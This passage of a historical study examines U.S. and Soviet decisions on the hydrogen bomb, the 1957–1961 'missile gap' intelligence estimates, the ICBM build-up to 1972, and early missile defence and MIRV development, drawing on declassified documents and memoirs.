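Truman announced the first Soviet atomic test on 23 September 1949. For the next four months his advisers argued in secret over whether to respond by building a hydrogen bomb, which they called the "Super". A hydrogen bomb fuses light nuclei, which takes so much heat that an atomic bomb, which splits heavy nuclei, has to set it off. American physicists had studied the idea for seven years at low priority, without practical results. They expected the weapon to be up to 1,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Unlike Roosevelt in 1941, Truman received written advice from senior scientists not to build the weapon.

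### The case for holding back

The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran the American nuclear programme, put the question to its nine scientific advisers. Eight of them met on 29 and 30 October under Robert Oppenheimer. The General Advisory Committee (1949) supported most of the nuclear programme. It wanted the commission to study ways of producing more bomb material, develop atomic weapons for the battlefield and work on "boosting", in which a little fusion makes an atomic bomb more efficient. But no member would endorse a high-priority effort to build the Super.

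The committee thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the Super within five years, though only a full test could show whether a design worked. Herbert York, a physicist who had run the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, cites this estimate in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) against the charge that the committee exaggerated the technical difficulties to support a moral objection.

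All eight hoped the world could avoid the weapon, but they split over how firmly the United States should renounce it. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, signed a majority annex calling for an unconditional commitment never to produce it. They wrote that it might become "a weapon of genocide" because its power had no upper limit. They thought an American programme would not deter the Soviet Union from building one, and that existing atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate. They hoped that American restraint would set an example, but offered no evidence that Stalin would follow it.

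At the 1954 hearings on his security clearance, Oppenheimer struggled to say how absolute this position had been. He said the opposition could not have been unqualified and permanent. But he conceded that the annex opposed the programme itself, not just a crash effort, according to Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*.

The other two members, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wrote a minority annex. They wanted the president to declare the weapon wrong on ethical grounds and invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought the pledge could work without inspectors, because other countries would very probably detect a test. If a country broke the pledge, the United States would still have its atomic bombs. They did not say in the annex what should happen if Moscow refused to join, but according to the committee's main report, they wanted the American commitment to depend on the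 Soviet response.

The five commissioners were also divided. David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, sent Truman a memorandum, *Development of a "Super" Bomb* (Lilienthal, 1949), in which he and two colleagues advised against building the weapon at that time. Lilienthal thought it would add nothing to American strength and would encourage the public to rely on weapons of mass destruction. Henry Smyth noted that a decision to hold back would be easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead. All five agreed that Super programmes in both countries would intensify the arms race, and that Soviet scientists could probably build the weapon about as fast as the Americans.

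Even the two commissioners in the minority, Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss, recommended approaching Moscow through secret channels about controlling weapons of mass destruction before building the Super. They favored building it if that approach failed and the military agreed.

### The case for building

The physicist Edward Teller had been the Super's leading advocate for years. In October 1949 he joined a campaign for a crash programme with Strauss, the physicists Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez, and Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy. By York's summary, they argued that the Soviet Union would get the weapon sooner or later, and that renouncing it would make the United States a second-class power at best and amount to surrender at worst. They also saw no moral difference between the Super and any other weapon.

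In *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, Strauss (1949) gave the most detailed argument about Soviet behaviour. He wrote that the Soviet government had certainly known of the principle for some time and might already be well along in developing the weapon. He warned that if the United States alone gave it up, the Soviet Union could easily become the only country to have it. He did not expect the Kremlin to believe an American promise to give it up. And if the United States later reversed that decision during a crisis, Moscow might see this as a sign of hostile intent.

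The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) told the defence secretary that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the hydrogen bomb if the United States did not. They thought the weapon might deter war, and that one hydrogen bomb could replace several atomic bombs. They added that American restraint would not stop others from developing it.

These arguments rested on what Soviet scientists could do, because American officials had no proof of a Soviet hydrogen bomb programme. Secretary of State Dean Acheson's advisers all agreed that they had to assume there was one. The programme did exist, though they did not know how far it had progressed.

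### Truman's decision

Truman appointed Acheson, Lilienthal and the defence secretary, Louis Johnson, to advise him. According to a 1982 article in The New York Review of Books by McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, Truman had already decided by 19 January 1950 that the Joint Chiefs' paper "made good sense". He also wanted to act before the newspapers started a public debate.

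The three advisers took their recommendation to Truman on 31 January, in a meeting that lasted seven minutes. He asked whether the Russians could build the bomb. When everyone nodded, he said the United States had no choice. This account comes from one of Acheson's assistants, who probably heard it from Acheson soon afterwards. Truman's question did not address whether an agreement might stop the Soviet government from building the bomb. Leaving this out amounts to setting the probability of restraint at zero in the two-player example.

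Truman (1950), in *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, said only that he had told the commission to "continue its work" on atomic weapons of all kinds, including the hydrogen bomb. In a letter to Lilienthal the same day, Truman (1950) ordered the commission to find out whether the weapon was feasible and to set the pace of the work jointly with the Defense Department. A secret order in early March called for an all-out effort.

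Bundy thought Truman chose correctly between the two options he was given, building the weapon or renouncing it unilaterally. But he argued that Truman should also have considered offering Moscow a ban on thermonuclear tests. Neither side could be sure of having a hydrogen bomb without testing it, and the methods that had detected the Soviet atomic test could have revealed violations without inspectors. Theoretical work could have continued in the meantime. Bundy said that no one presented such alternatives to Truman, which is a slight overstatement. The commission's memorandum described Fermi and Rabi's conditional pledge and Dean's proposed approach to Moscow, but no official developed either idea into a detailed plan.

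### The Soviet decision

Goncharov later used Russian archives in *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program* (1996) to show that Soviet work began well before Truman's decision. In September 1945 the physicist Yakov Frenkel suggested using atomic bombs to fuse light nuclei, without knowing that Soviet agents were already reporting similar research in the United States. That November Beria sent a physicist to Copenhagen to ask Niels Bohr about the reports, and Bohr replied that he did not believe in such a bomb. His answer did not convince the project's leaders, but it strengthened the case for concentrating on the atomic bomb. In June 1946 a small group under Yakov Zeldovich began to study the theory of the hydrogen bomb.

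The Soviet government stepped up the work in 1948 in response to detailed papers on American research into the Super, which Klaus Fuchs gave a Soviet agent in London on 13 March. Stalin, Molotov and Beria received a translation on 20 April. They took it as evidence that the Americans might be close to a major advance, and Beria asked for proposals on 23 April. On 10 June the government ordered its weapons laboratory to find out by 1 June 1949 whether a hydrogen bomb was feasible. It also gave the Academy's Physics Institute 48 hours to form a theoretical group under Igor Tamm. The group included Andrei Sakharov, then 27.

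The Soviet Union was reacting to American research, 19 months before Truman approved an American programme. At the time the Super was a low priority in the United States, and American physicists later abandoned the design that Fuchs had described. The Soviet leaders had mistaken a study for a more serious effort. Truman's advisers then used the possibility of a Soviet programme as their reason to start an American one.

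By autumn 1948 Sakharov had thought of a different design, and Beria heard about it in April 1949, before the first Soviet atomic test. Beria personally asked him to move to the weapons laboratory, an offer he could not refuse, according to sakharov.space. He moved there permanently in March 1950.

On 26 February 1950, less than four weeks after Truman's announcement, the Soviet government issued a new order to develop the hydrogen bomb, including Sakharov's design. The timing suggests that the announcement added urgency, although the success of the atomic bomb had also freed scientists for other work. The announcement cannot have caused the Soviet programme, which was already under way.

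### The tests

Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a workable American design in early 1951. The Americans first tested it on 1 November 1952, in an explosion code-named Mike. The Soviet Union tested Sakharov's bomb nine months later, and its leader, Georgi Malenkov, celebrated it as a hydrogen bomb. The table compares the main tests, using later Russian figures for the Soviet yields.

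| Date | Country and test | Yield | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 1952 | United States, Mike | 10 megatons | Two-stage hydrogen device, too large to use as a weapon |
| November 1952 | United States, King | 500 kilotons | Atomic bomb without fusion |
| 12 August 1953 | Soviet Union, "Joe 4" | About 400 kilotons | Atomic bomb with some fusion fuel |
| 1 March 1954 | United States, Bravo | 15 megatons | Two-stage hydrogen bomb that could be adapted for aircraft |
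| 22 November 1955 | Soviet Union, RDS-37 | About 1.6 megatons | Two-stage hydrogen bomb, dropped from an aircraft |

The 1953 Soviet device used a large atomic explosion to burn a fairly small amount of fusion fuel. In a two-stage bomb, a fairly small atomic explosion sets off a separate and much larger fusion explosion, so designers can increase its power by adding cheap fuel. Mike was about 25 times as powerful as the Soviet device. Even King, which used no fusion, was more powerful. But the Soviet device used a more practical fuel than Mike, and York thought Soviet engineers could easily have turned it into a weapon.

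The Soviet Union reached the two-stage design in November 1955. The crew of the Tu-16 bomber had to abandon a first test attempt on 20 November because clouds hid the target, according to *Sakharov's turning point* (2014). For years many writers said the Soviet Union had been only about ten months behind the United States. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Sakharov's H-bomb* (1990) rejected this and put the gap between comparable tests at three years. The mistake had mattered in the debate because it made Truman's decision seem to have come just in time, as Strauss claimed. He said that if the United States had waited for a Soviet test, it might never have had the chance to catch up.

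### Whether the United States could have waited

York disagreed, both in his book *The Advisors* and in his 1975 article. He imagined that the United States had renounced the Super in 1950 but kept improving its atomic bombs, while the Soviet Union ignored its restraint. The Soviet test of August 1953 would then have led to an American crash programme, which at the pace of the real one would have produced an explosion like Mike by April 1956. York thought the explosion could have come as early as September 1955, because computers had improved and tests of boosting would have supplied useful data.

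In what York called the "worst plausible" case, the Soviet Union would still have tested its two-stage bomb in November 1955. Either country might then have been first by a few months. But building a large number of weapons takes several years after a successful test, and the United States had more production capacity and a large stock of atomic bombs. York thought it more likely that the Soviet bomb would have come in 1957 or 1958. Without the Mike test, Soviet scientists would not have known that a much better design existed, and they would have had no fallout to analyse.

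If York is right, restraint would have done the United States little harm even if the Soviet Union had not reciprocated. In the two-player example, the payoff for restraining alone would rise from 0 to about 2, the same as when both sides build. Restraint would then be the better choice if there were any chance that the rival would hold back too. York thought the chance of avoiding the weapon altogether was much less than even, but worth a small risk. A delay might have left the decision to Eisenhower and Khrushchev, who were more interested in arms control than Truman and Stalin were.

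Bundy found York's argument persuasive technically but not politically, because a president who had renounced the hydrogen bomb would have suffered severe political damage after an apparent Soviet breakthrough. York's calculation also depends on information Truman did not have. In January 1950 nobody knew how long either country would take to build the bomb, and Strauss thought the Soviet Union might be years ahead.

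In his *Memoirs* (1990), Sakharov wrote that Stalin and the other Soviet leaders already understood what the weapon could do and that nothing would have stopped them from developing it. He thought they would have taken American restraint for either a trick or a sign of stupidity and weakness. In both cases they would have carried on, to avoid a trap or to exploit their rival's mistake. His account matches the deterrence model of a rival and supports Strauss's prediction that the Kremlin would not believe an American promise.

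Sakharov worked on the programme, but he was a young physicist in 1950 and did not take part in Stalin's decisions. Stalin's suspicion of the Baruch Plan supports Sakharov's view. The 1948 orders are less helpful. They came when Soviet leaders believed the American work was advancing, so they do not show what Stalin would have done if he had learned that it had stopped.

York and Sakharov disagree less than they seem to. York assumes in his scenarios that Stalin would have ignored American restraint. He argues that Soviet scientists would have made slower progress without an American test to learn from, whatever their leaders ordered.

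The archives have not settled whether York was right that Mike showed Soviet scientists where to look. Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea* says it is still unclear how they reached the two-stage design so quickly, because the documents that might explain it are still secret. Goncharov found that Fuchs's papers of 1948 included an early two-stage arrangement for igniting the bomb. Sakharov thought of a related idea in January 1949 but returned to it only five years later, after the Americans had tested Mike. That timing fits York's view but does not prove it.

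The American writers Daniel Hirsch and William Mathews suggested that fallout from the Mike test had revealed the secret of the bomb's design to Soviet scientists. The Soviet weapons designers Khariton, Adamskii and Smirnov rejected this in *On the making of the Soviet hydrogen (thermonuclear) bomb* (1996). Even if the designers were right, Soviet scientists could still have learned from the size of the explosion that a better design was possible.

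### The proposal to postpone the first test

Some of the same scientists tried again to stop the weapon in 1952, before Mike. The State Department set up a panel on disarmament that spring. *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) lists its members as Oppenheimer, Vannevar Bush, the CIA's Allen Dulles, John Dickey of Dartmouth College and Joseph Johnson of the Carnegie Endowment. Bundy was its secretary, so when he later supported a test ban as a historian, he was writing about a debate he had been involved in. In May the panel agreed to propose postponing the first thermonuclear test, which the government had scheduled for three days before the presidential election.

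Bush thought the first test would end the last chance of keeping hydrogen bombs out of the world's arsenals. He testified at the Oppenheimer hearings in 1954 that a ban on tests was the only agreement with the Soviet Union he had considered possible, because each side could detect violations for itself. He also thought it wrong to present a newly elected president with a test that had already taken place.

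Bush made his case privately to Acheson, who would not try to change a plan that had gained so much technical and political momentum. According to Bundy, nobody asked Truman to delay the test for the sake of an agreement. Truman did hear a separate suggestion to wait until after the election, but he thought waiting would let politics interfere with national security.

A test ban would have suited Stalin better than the Baruch Plan because it would not have opened his country to inspectors. But it would have left the United States with many more atomic bombs than the Soviet Union, and he would have had to stop Sakharov's bomb before its first test. On a strict reading, the ban Bundy described would also have ruled out tests of boosting, which the General Advisory Committee wanted to continue.

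Stalin died in March 1953, four months after Mike. If the Americans had postponed the test until that spring, both countries would have had new leaders before either had exploded a hydrogen bomb. Sakharov's judgement about Stalin and Beria would then have been less relevant, because Beria lost power in June. But by then the Soviet scientists were weeks from their own test, and Malenkov would have had to cancel it in return for an American promise.

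## The missile gap and the build-up of long-range missiles, 1957 to 1972

Once both countries had hydrogen bombs, they competed over how to deliver them. In August 1957 the Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a land-based missile with a range above about 5,500 km. The missile could reach the United States in about half an hour, while a bomber needed many hours. In October the same type of rocket put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. According to RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021), these two launches made the American public fear a "missile gap", a large and growing Soviet lead in ICBMs.

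The Soviet missile lead that American officials feared never existed. But by the time they could be sure of this, they had begun a large missile programme, and in the following decade the Soviet Union built more ICBMs than the United States.

### The scare

In November 1957 a panel of outside experts, named after its first chairman, Rowan Gaither, gave President Eisenhower a secret report. The panel warned that by 1959 Soviet ICBMs might be able to destroy American bombers on their airfields. It recommended raising the planned initial force of American ICBMs from 80 to 600. Newspapers reported the main conclusions within weeks.

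The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the fear. In November 1959 he told journalists that a single factory had produced 250 missiles with hydrogen warheads in a year. The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) observed that Soviet leaders had begun to use their ICBMs for intimidation before any were operational. Americans who believed these boasts had as much reason to arm as if the missiles had been real.

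### The forecasts

The main American forecasts were the National Intelligence Estimates, joint judgements by the CIA, the State Department and the intelligence branches of the armed services that also recorded their disagreements. In August 1958, in *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*, the analysts wrote that the Soviet Union could have 100 operational ICBMs in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962. They explained in a footnote that they had picked these numbers arbitrarily to measure what Soviet industry could do, not to predict what it would do. The public debate was less careful. According to the CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?*, the gap that people argued about was the difference between mistaken estimates of future Soviet strength and the number of ICBMs the United States planned to have.

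The White House and Congress wanted to know what the Soviet Union was deploying. In response, the CIA scheduled three major estimates for late 1959, according to its internal history, *Closing the Missile Gap* (1975). Two of them forecast numbers of launchers, which matter more than numbers of missiles because a missile can't be used in an attack without a launch pad, fuel and a crew. The table shows how the forecasts of Soviet ICBM launchers changed.

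| Date of estimate | Main figure for mid-1961 | Air Force figure | Army and Navy figure | Main figure for mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 | about 140 | 350–450 |
| August 1960 | 150 | 200 | 50 | 400 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | at least 120 | no more than a few | 150–300 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | about 50 | 10–25 | 75–125 |

The main figures in that row are the CIA's, because the agencies could not agree in August 1960. The row's mid-1961 figures come from an internal CIA memorandum, *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961).

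In *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, issued in August 1960, the analysts admitted that they could not positively identify a single operational launch site outside the test range. They relied partly on indirect evidence, including their beliefs about Soviet strategy and their sense of how fast the programme was moving. In effect, they filled gaps in the evidence with assumptions about what a sensible enemy would want. For example, the February estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, calculated how many ICBMs Soviet planners would need to cripple the American bomber force on the ground.

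The head of Army intelligence objected, correctly, that the failure to find sites was itself evidence and that dismissing it led to overestimates. The Air Force's head of intelligence argued instead from Soviet aims. He thought the Kremlin wanted "decisive military superiority", and forecast 640 launchers by mid-1963 and 880 a year later. The Air Force operated the American ICBMs and most of the bombers, so a forecast of a large Soviet force strengthened its claim on the defence budget, for which the Army and Navy were also competing. The size of each service's forecast matched its interest, though this does not prove that anyone was dishonest. British analysts worked from much the same raw intelligence and came closer to the truth about Soviet ICBMs, which suggests that assumptions caused much of the American error.

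### What the photographs showed

American satellites began to send back photographs of the Soviet Union in August 1960. On 21 September 1961, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* cut the estimate of Soviet ICBM launchers to between 10 and 25, with only the Air Force dissenting. Analysts had found only five confirmed or possible ICBM complexes and had ruled out many suspected sites. They believed they had good coverage of more than half of the areas most likely to contain ICBMs.

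Even 10 launchers may have been too high an estimate. In 1963, *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* concluded that the Soviet Union had built only four launchers for its first ICBM, the missile that had caused the scare. In September 1961 the United States had about 60 ICBMs, about 80 missiles on submarines, and a much larger bomber force than the Soviet Union.

The analysts thought Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of these ICBMs, because they were too cumbersome for large-scale use, and to press ahead with a smaller type. The Soviet Union had instead put its effort into medium-range missiles and had 250 to 300 launchers for them, mostly within range of Western Europe. Americans feared a crash ICBM programme at a time when the Soviet Union was holding back for technical reasons, not as a gesture. Khrushchev hid this restraint by boasting, so it could not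 reassure anyone.

In 1968 the CIA admitted in *Intelligence Aspects of the "Missile Gap"* that the estimates had "grossly overestimated" the Soviet force. But it maintained that the estimates had only contributed to the crisis, which it blamed on the impression made by Soviet missile and space launches and on public comparisons with American plans.

### Why the United States kept building

The United States eventually built 1,000 Minuteman missiles, which used solid fuel and stood ready in underground silos, and 41 submarines carrying 16 Polaris missiles each. The missile gap explains the early haste better than it explains these final numbers. Eisenhower's government had started both programmes. In March 1961, six months before the analysts made their largest cut to the estimate of Soviet missiles, President Kennedy asked Congress to speed up the Polaris submarines and double the capacity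 to produce Minuteman. But his government had not yet settled how many missiles to build. The State Department's list of documents for *September 1961* shows that General Curtis LeMay, the Air Force chief of staff, submitted his recommendations for the forces of 1963 to 1967 on 18 September, three days before the new estimate. McNamara sent Kennedy his own proposals on 23 September, two days after it.

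By then the government had plans, contracts and a public commitment to catch up, and the Air Force wanted far more missiles than it got. According to the military writer John D. Gresham, the head of Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and ICBMs, pressed for about 10,000 Minuteman missiles. Several White House advisers thought a few hundred would be enough. McNamara reportedly told Kennedy that just under 1,000 was the lowest number he could defend in Congress. This bargaining belongs in Richardson's *g*, the reasons to arm that do not depend on the rival's weapons, although the Air Force used the Soviet threat to make its case.

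Officials also wanted to guard against what the Soviet Union might do next. Even according to the revised estimate, Soviet leaders wanted several hundred ICBM launchers and could add 100 or even 150 a year from about 1963. Silos and submarines take years to build, so a government that waited for proof might have responded too late. McNamara admitted in 1967 that the resulting American force was larger than the country needed.

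In February 1960 the analysts predicted that the American silos planned for after 1961 would cause a "steep increase" in the number of ICBMs the Soviet Union needed, because a protected missile is harder to destroy than a bomber on a runway. They also thought Soviet leaders would avoid a crash programme partly because it would provoke American countermeasures. But they treated approved American programmes as fixed, since their task was to forecast Soviet forces, not to work out whether a smaller American force would lead to a smaller Soviet one.

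### The launchers on each side

| Year | US ICBMs | US submarine missiles | Soviet ICBMs | Soviet submarine missiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | about 60 | about 80 | 10–25 | under 100, short-range |
| 1964 | more than 800 | more than 300 | about 200 | about 100, mostly short-range |
| 1967 | 1,054 | 656 | about 700 | about 100, mostly short-range |
| 1970 | 1,054 | 656 | about 1,450 | about 300 |
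| 1972 | 1,054 | 656 | 1,527 | 516 |

Most of these figures are approximate because counts changed quickly within a year. The Soviet figures for 1972 come from a CIA count for 1 October, in a document on The Black Vault, a website that collects declassified papers. For 1970, *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) gives 1,254, a figure that comes from the papers of a Soviet defence official and excludes about 200 older missiles.

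This time American forecasters made the opposite mistake. According to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development*, they underestimated how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed the American missiles. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter later reached a similar conclusion about the 1960s forecasts.

### The Cuban crisis and the Soviet build-up

In October 1961 McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, said in a speech that the United States was far ahead, which exposed Khrushchev's bluff. The following year Khrushchev secretly sent medium-range missiles to Cuba. Historians disagree about how much he wanted to protect Cuba and how much he wanted to make up for his shortage of ICBMs, but he had many medium-range missiles, and from Cuba they could reach the United States. Kennedy forced him to withdraw them. A Soviet diplomat, Vasily Kuznetsov, reportedly told his American counterpart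 afterwards that the Americans would never be able to do this to the Soviet Union again.

The Defense Department's official history dates the concerted Soviet build-up from the Soviet defeat in the Cuban missile crisis. The crisis cannot be the whole explanation, because the Soviet government had approved the heavy R-36 missile six months earlier, in April 1962, and American analysts already thought in 1961 that Moscow wanted several hundred launchers. But the Soviet government approved the UR-100, a light and fairly cheap missile, in March 1963, five months after the crisis. Podvig's figures show 990 UR-100s in service by 1971, almost the same as the number of Minuteman missiles. The match could be a coincidence, but together with the timing it suggests that Soviet planners were responding to the American force.

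Between 1957 and 1961 the United States reacted to expected Soviet missiles, most of which did not exist. The Soviet Union, by contrast, could follow the American programme, because Congress debated it in public and newspapers reported the planned numbers. American analysts assumed in 1960 that Soviet planners could estimate it fairly accurately from open sources. Up to the late 1960s the Soviet build-up was thus largely a reaction to weapons that were already in place or publicly on order. In Richardson's equations, one side's overestimate raises both sides' arms, and Soviet planners had to respond to the American missiles whether or not a mistake had helped to produce them.

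### Why the Soviet Union built past parity

The Soviet build-up that followed is harder to explain as a reaction to American numbers. The United States stopped adding launchers in 1967, but by October 1972 the Soviet Union had 473 more ICBMs than the United States.

Part of the difference comes from counting ICBMs alone. The United States had more missiles on submarines and many more long-range bombers. Former Soviet officials said that land-based missiles were cheaper and that geography made it hard to deploy submarines. The CIA's 1972 count also includes 120 missiles that may have been intended for Europe.

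The same officials gave several other reasons to John Hines, a former US army officer and defence analyst, who interviewed them mostly in Moscow from 1990. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) summarises the interviews. The Soviet Union wanted more ICBMs than the United States because its leaders believed Washington was trying to keep its lead, and that they would fall seriously behind unless they overtook it. By this account, they were now reacting to weapons they expected. Almost all the interviewees had thought the United States was preparing to strike first. Some pointed to satellite photographs of American silos, which looked poorly protected and close together, and concluded that nobody would build missiles that way unless they meant to fire first.

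Podvig's figures show why Americans could easily have drawn the same conclusion about the Soviet Union. The silos of its main missiles of the 1960s could withstand no more than 30 pounds per square inch of pressure, so few would have survived an American attack. He writes that this effectively limited the force to striking first. Soviet military leaders of the time thought retaliation nearly impossible and wanted to be able to forestall an attack. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, officials argued so fiercely over whether to keep such vulnerable missiles that people called the dispute the "small civil war". They chose multiple warheads and stronger silos. If safe retaliation had been the main aim from the start, the Soviet Union would probably have built fewer missiles and stronger silos earlier. The emphasis on quantity suggests that matching American numbers mattered at least as much,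 whether for status or for use in a first strike.

Hines (1995), in *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985*, found that Soviet strategists thought the nuclear balance was stable only when one side was clearly superior, and that this had to be the Soviet side. They wanted superiority to protect the country and its influence in Europe and elsewhere, and did not expect to win a nuclear war. This fits neither the spiral model nor the deterrence model neatly. The strategists were afraid, but they would not have felt safe with equality, so American restraint alone could hardly have satisfied them.

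But Hines also thought that American actions had relatively little effect on the size of the Soviet force. He and Podvig gave more weight to the influence of the defence industry. According to the interviews, the industry delivered more weapons than the armed forces had requested, and rival design bureaus built different ICBMs for the same task. Industry officials resisted cuts because workers would lose their jobs. Podvig found that Soviet leaders chose three new missiles for the 1970s largely to satisfy the bureaus and to save money on converting silos.

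This evidence fits the 1970s better than the 1960s. Podvig's argument is about the later programme, and many of the complaints in the interviews concern the years when Leonid Brezhnev was ill and industry leaders exercised the power he could not. Rivalry between bureaus can explain why the Soviet Union had several types of missile for one job, but it less easily explains why the total rose from about 200 to 1,500 in eight years. Hines acknowledged that memories fade, that people defend their old institutions, and that he could not check the interviews against most Soviet documents from after 1963. Retired generals also had an obvious reason to blame the industrialists. Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who sponsored the research, was not entirely convinced that industry had decided the size of the force.

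Arms control started too late to prevent most of the build-up. According to Savel'yev and Detinov's *The Big Five* (1995), the Soviet leadership set up its commission for supervising arms negotiations in 1969. By then the Soviet Union had nearly caught up with the United States in ICBMs. In May 1972 the two governments agreed to freeze the number of missile launchers for five years.

Between 1967 and 1972 the United States stopped adding launchers but kept adding warheads. From 1970 it was fitting several warheads each to about half of its ICBMs, so Soviet planners faced a growing threat from the same 1,054 silos. The period is therefore not a clear case of one side holding back while the other did not.

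## Missile defence and multiple warheads, 1962 to 1993

An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system shoots down incoming warheads, so it can provoke a rival by threatening to weaken the rival's ability to retaliate. In the 1960s the Soviet Union began building an ABM system around Moscow. The United States developed multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile carry several warheads, each aimed at its own target. Records of the decision show that the United States had motives besides countering Soviet defences, though many people have described MIRVs as its answer to them. A 1972 treaty between the two governments limited their missile defences but not MIRVs. In 1983 President Reagan revived the issue of missile defence by proposing interceptors in space.

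### The arithmetic of defence

Suppose one side has 100 missiles with one warhead each, and the other has 100 perfect interceptors. No warhead gets through. If the first side puts three warheads on each missile, it can send 300, and 200 get through. The defender then needs 200 more interceptors to stop them all, although the attacker has built no extra missiles.

A defence too weak to stop a full attack may still stop retaliation. If the side with interceptors strikes first and destroys 80 of its rival's 100 single-warhead missiles, it needs only 20 interceptors to stop the rest. If each missile carried three warheads, the 20 surviving missiles would carry 60, and 40 would get past the 20 interceptors.

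But MIRVs also make a first strike more attractive. If each missile carries one warhead, an attacker needs at least one missile to destroy each enemy missile in its silo. With three perfectly accurate warheads on each, 34 missiles could destroy 100.

How many interceptors and warheads the two sides add depends partly on what each costs. McNamara estimated these costs in late 1966 in a *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*. He assumed that the Soviet Union would answer an American ABM system with mobile ICBMs. If Soviet leaders thought 22 million American deaths would be enough to deter Washington, they could offset every $4 of American defence with $1 of missiles. If they thought it would take 44 million, they would have to match American spending, and at 66 million they would have to spend $1.67 for every American dollar. By his figures, the common claim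 that attack is cheaper than defence held only if Soviet leaders thought fewer than 44 million deaths would be enough.

McNamara also estimated how many Americans would die if the Soviet Union struck first in 1976.

| American defence | Investment cost | US deaths if the Soviet Union did not respond to the defence | US deaths if it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100 million | – |
| Thin national cover, extra protection for 25 cities | $9.9 billion | 15 million | 90 million |
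| Thin national cover, heavier protection for 50 cities | $19.4 billion | 10 million | 75 million |

He thought it "most unrealistic" to expect no response, and concluded that a heavy defence would raise both countries' spending without making either safer. By his own figures, the larger system would still save 25 million lives, but he had assumed that the interceptors would work well, and he expected the final bill to be 50 to 100 per cent higher than estimated.

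### Moscow and the Tallinn line

The United States began preparing to defeat Soviet missile defences before the Soviet Union had deployed any. An American spy plane photographed two large radars at a Soviet test site in April 1960. In 1961, according to CSIS's *Countermeasures, Penetration Aids, and Missile Defense*, the US Air Force sped up its work on penetration aids, which are decoys and other devices that help warheads get past a defence. By late 1966 the United States had spent about $1.2 billion on them over five or six years.

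The Moscow system turned out to be weak. Its interceptor, which the Americans called Galosh, appeared in a parade in November 1964. McNamara's memorandum described it as large and slow to accelerate. The system's radars turned mechanically, so they could follow few targets at once. The Americans had already abandoned that type of radar for missile defence. The Soviet Union planned 128 launchers and built 64. Manteuffel, in *An enigma behind the curtain*, attributes the cut to Soviet leaders recognising that the system was futile.

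Another set of launch sites worried the Americans more. In July 1964 a satellite photographed two of them under construction, near Tallinn in Estonia and Cherepovets in northern Russia. The Soviet Union eventually built the "Tallinn line" at over 100 locations, with 18 to 30 launchers at each. If the line's missiles had even a modest ability to hit warheads, they could have affected the nuclear balance. The photographs showed roads, fences and launch positions, but not what the missiles could do.

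American intelligence agencies argued about the Tallinn line for seven years. In 1967 the CIA concluded that it was designed to shoot down aircraft. Its radars resembled older anti-aircraft radars, and the sites had no visible storage for nuclear warheads, which most analysts thought an ABM system would need. A shadow in a photograph had also led analysts to think that the missile had no wings. It did have wings, which suggested that it would fly within the atmosphere. The head of Air Force intelligence still maintained that the missile could intercept warheads above the atmosphere, more than 110 km away.

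As in the missile gap, each service's view suited its interests. A CIA officer pointed out at the time that the Army, which thought the line might stop missiles, would run any American ABM system. The Air Force would get new missiles to overcome a Soviet ABM system, although it was also responsible for getting its warheads to their targets. The Navy, whose submarines mostly operated outside the area the line covered, thought the line had a negligible ability to stop missiles. The last dissent disappeared from the annual estimates in 1971. The line's missile was an anti-aircraft weapon, later known as the SA-5.

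Manteuffel suggests that Soviet designers may have had in mind the American B-70, a fast, high-flying bomber that the United States had since cancelled. If so, the Soviet response to a bomber that never entered service led the United States to respond to a missile defence that did not exist.

### The origins of MIRV

Manteuffel argues that the discovery of the Tallinn line led the American defence establishment to favour MIRVs. Decoys might fail if the defence was better than expected, so the only certain way to get through was to send more warheads than the enemy had interceptors, and MIRVs made this affordable. Until then, many officers had seen MIRVs as a way to save money by buying fewer missiles, which would leave the enemy fewer targets to destroy. In November 1964, four months after the photographs, the Defense Department decided to develop MIRVs for the land-based Minuteman and the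 submarine-launched Poseidon.

Milton Leitenberg disagreed in *The Origin of MIRV*, a mid-1980s case study that draws on Ted Greenwood's book *Making the MIRV* (1975). He thought the main motive was to hit more targets. John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research, told the Senate in 1968 that planners had found in 1961 and 1962 that they had more targets than Minuteman missiles. He said they had thought of MIRVs as a way to cover the extra targets, and had later found that MIRVs could also overcome a defence. Melvin Laird, then defence secretary, testified in 1969 that Congress had been funding the work before the Americans knew of the Galosh deployment. Both men were defending MIRVs when Soviet restraint on missile defence might have weakened the case for them, so they had some reason to play down the connection between the two.

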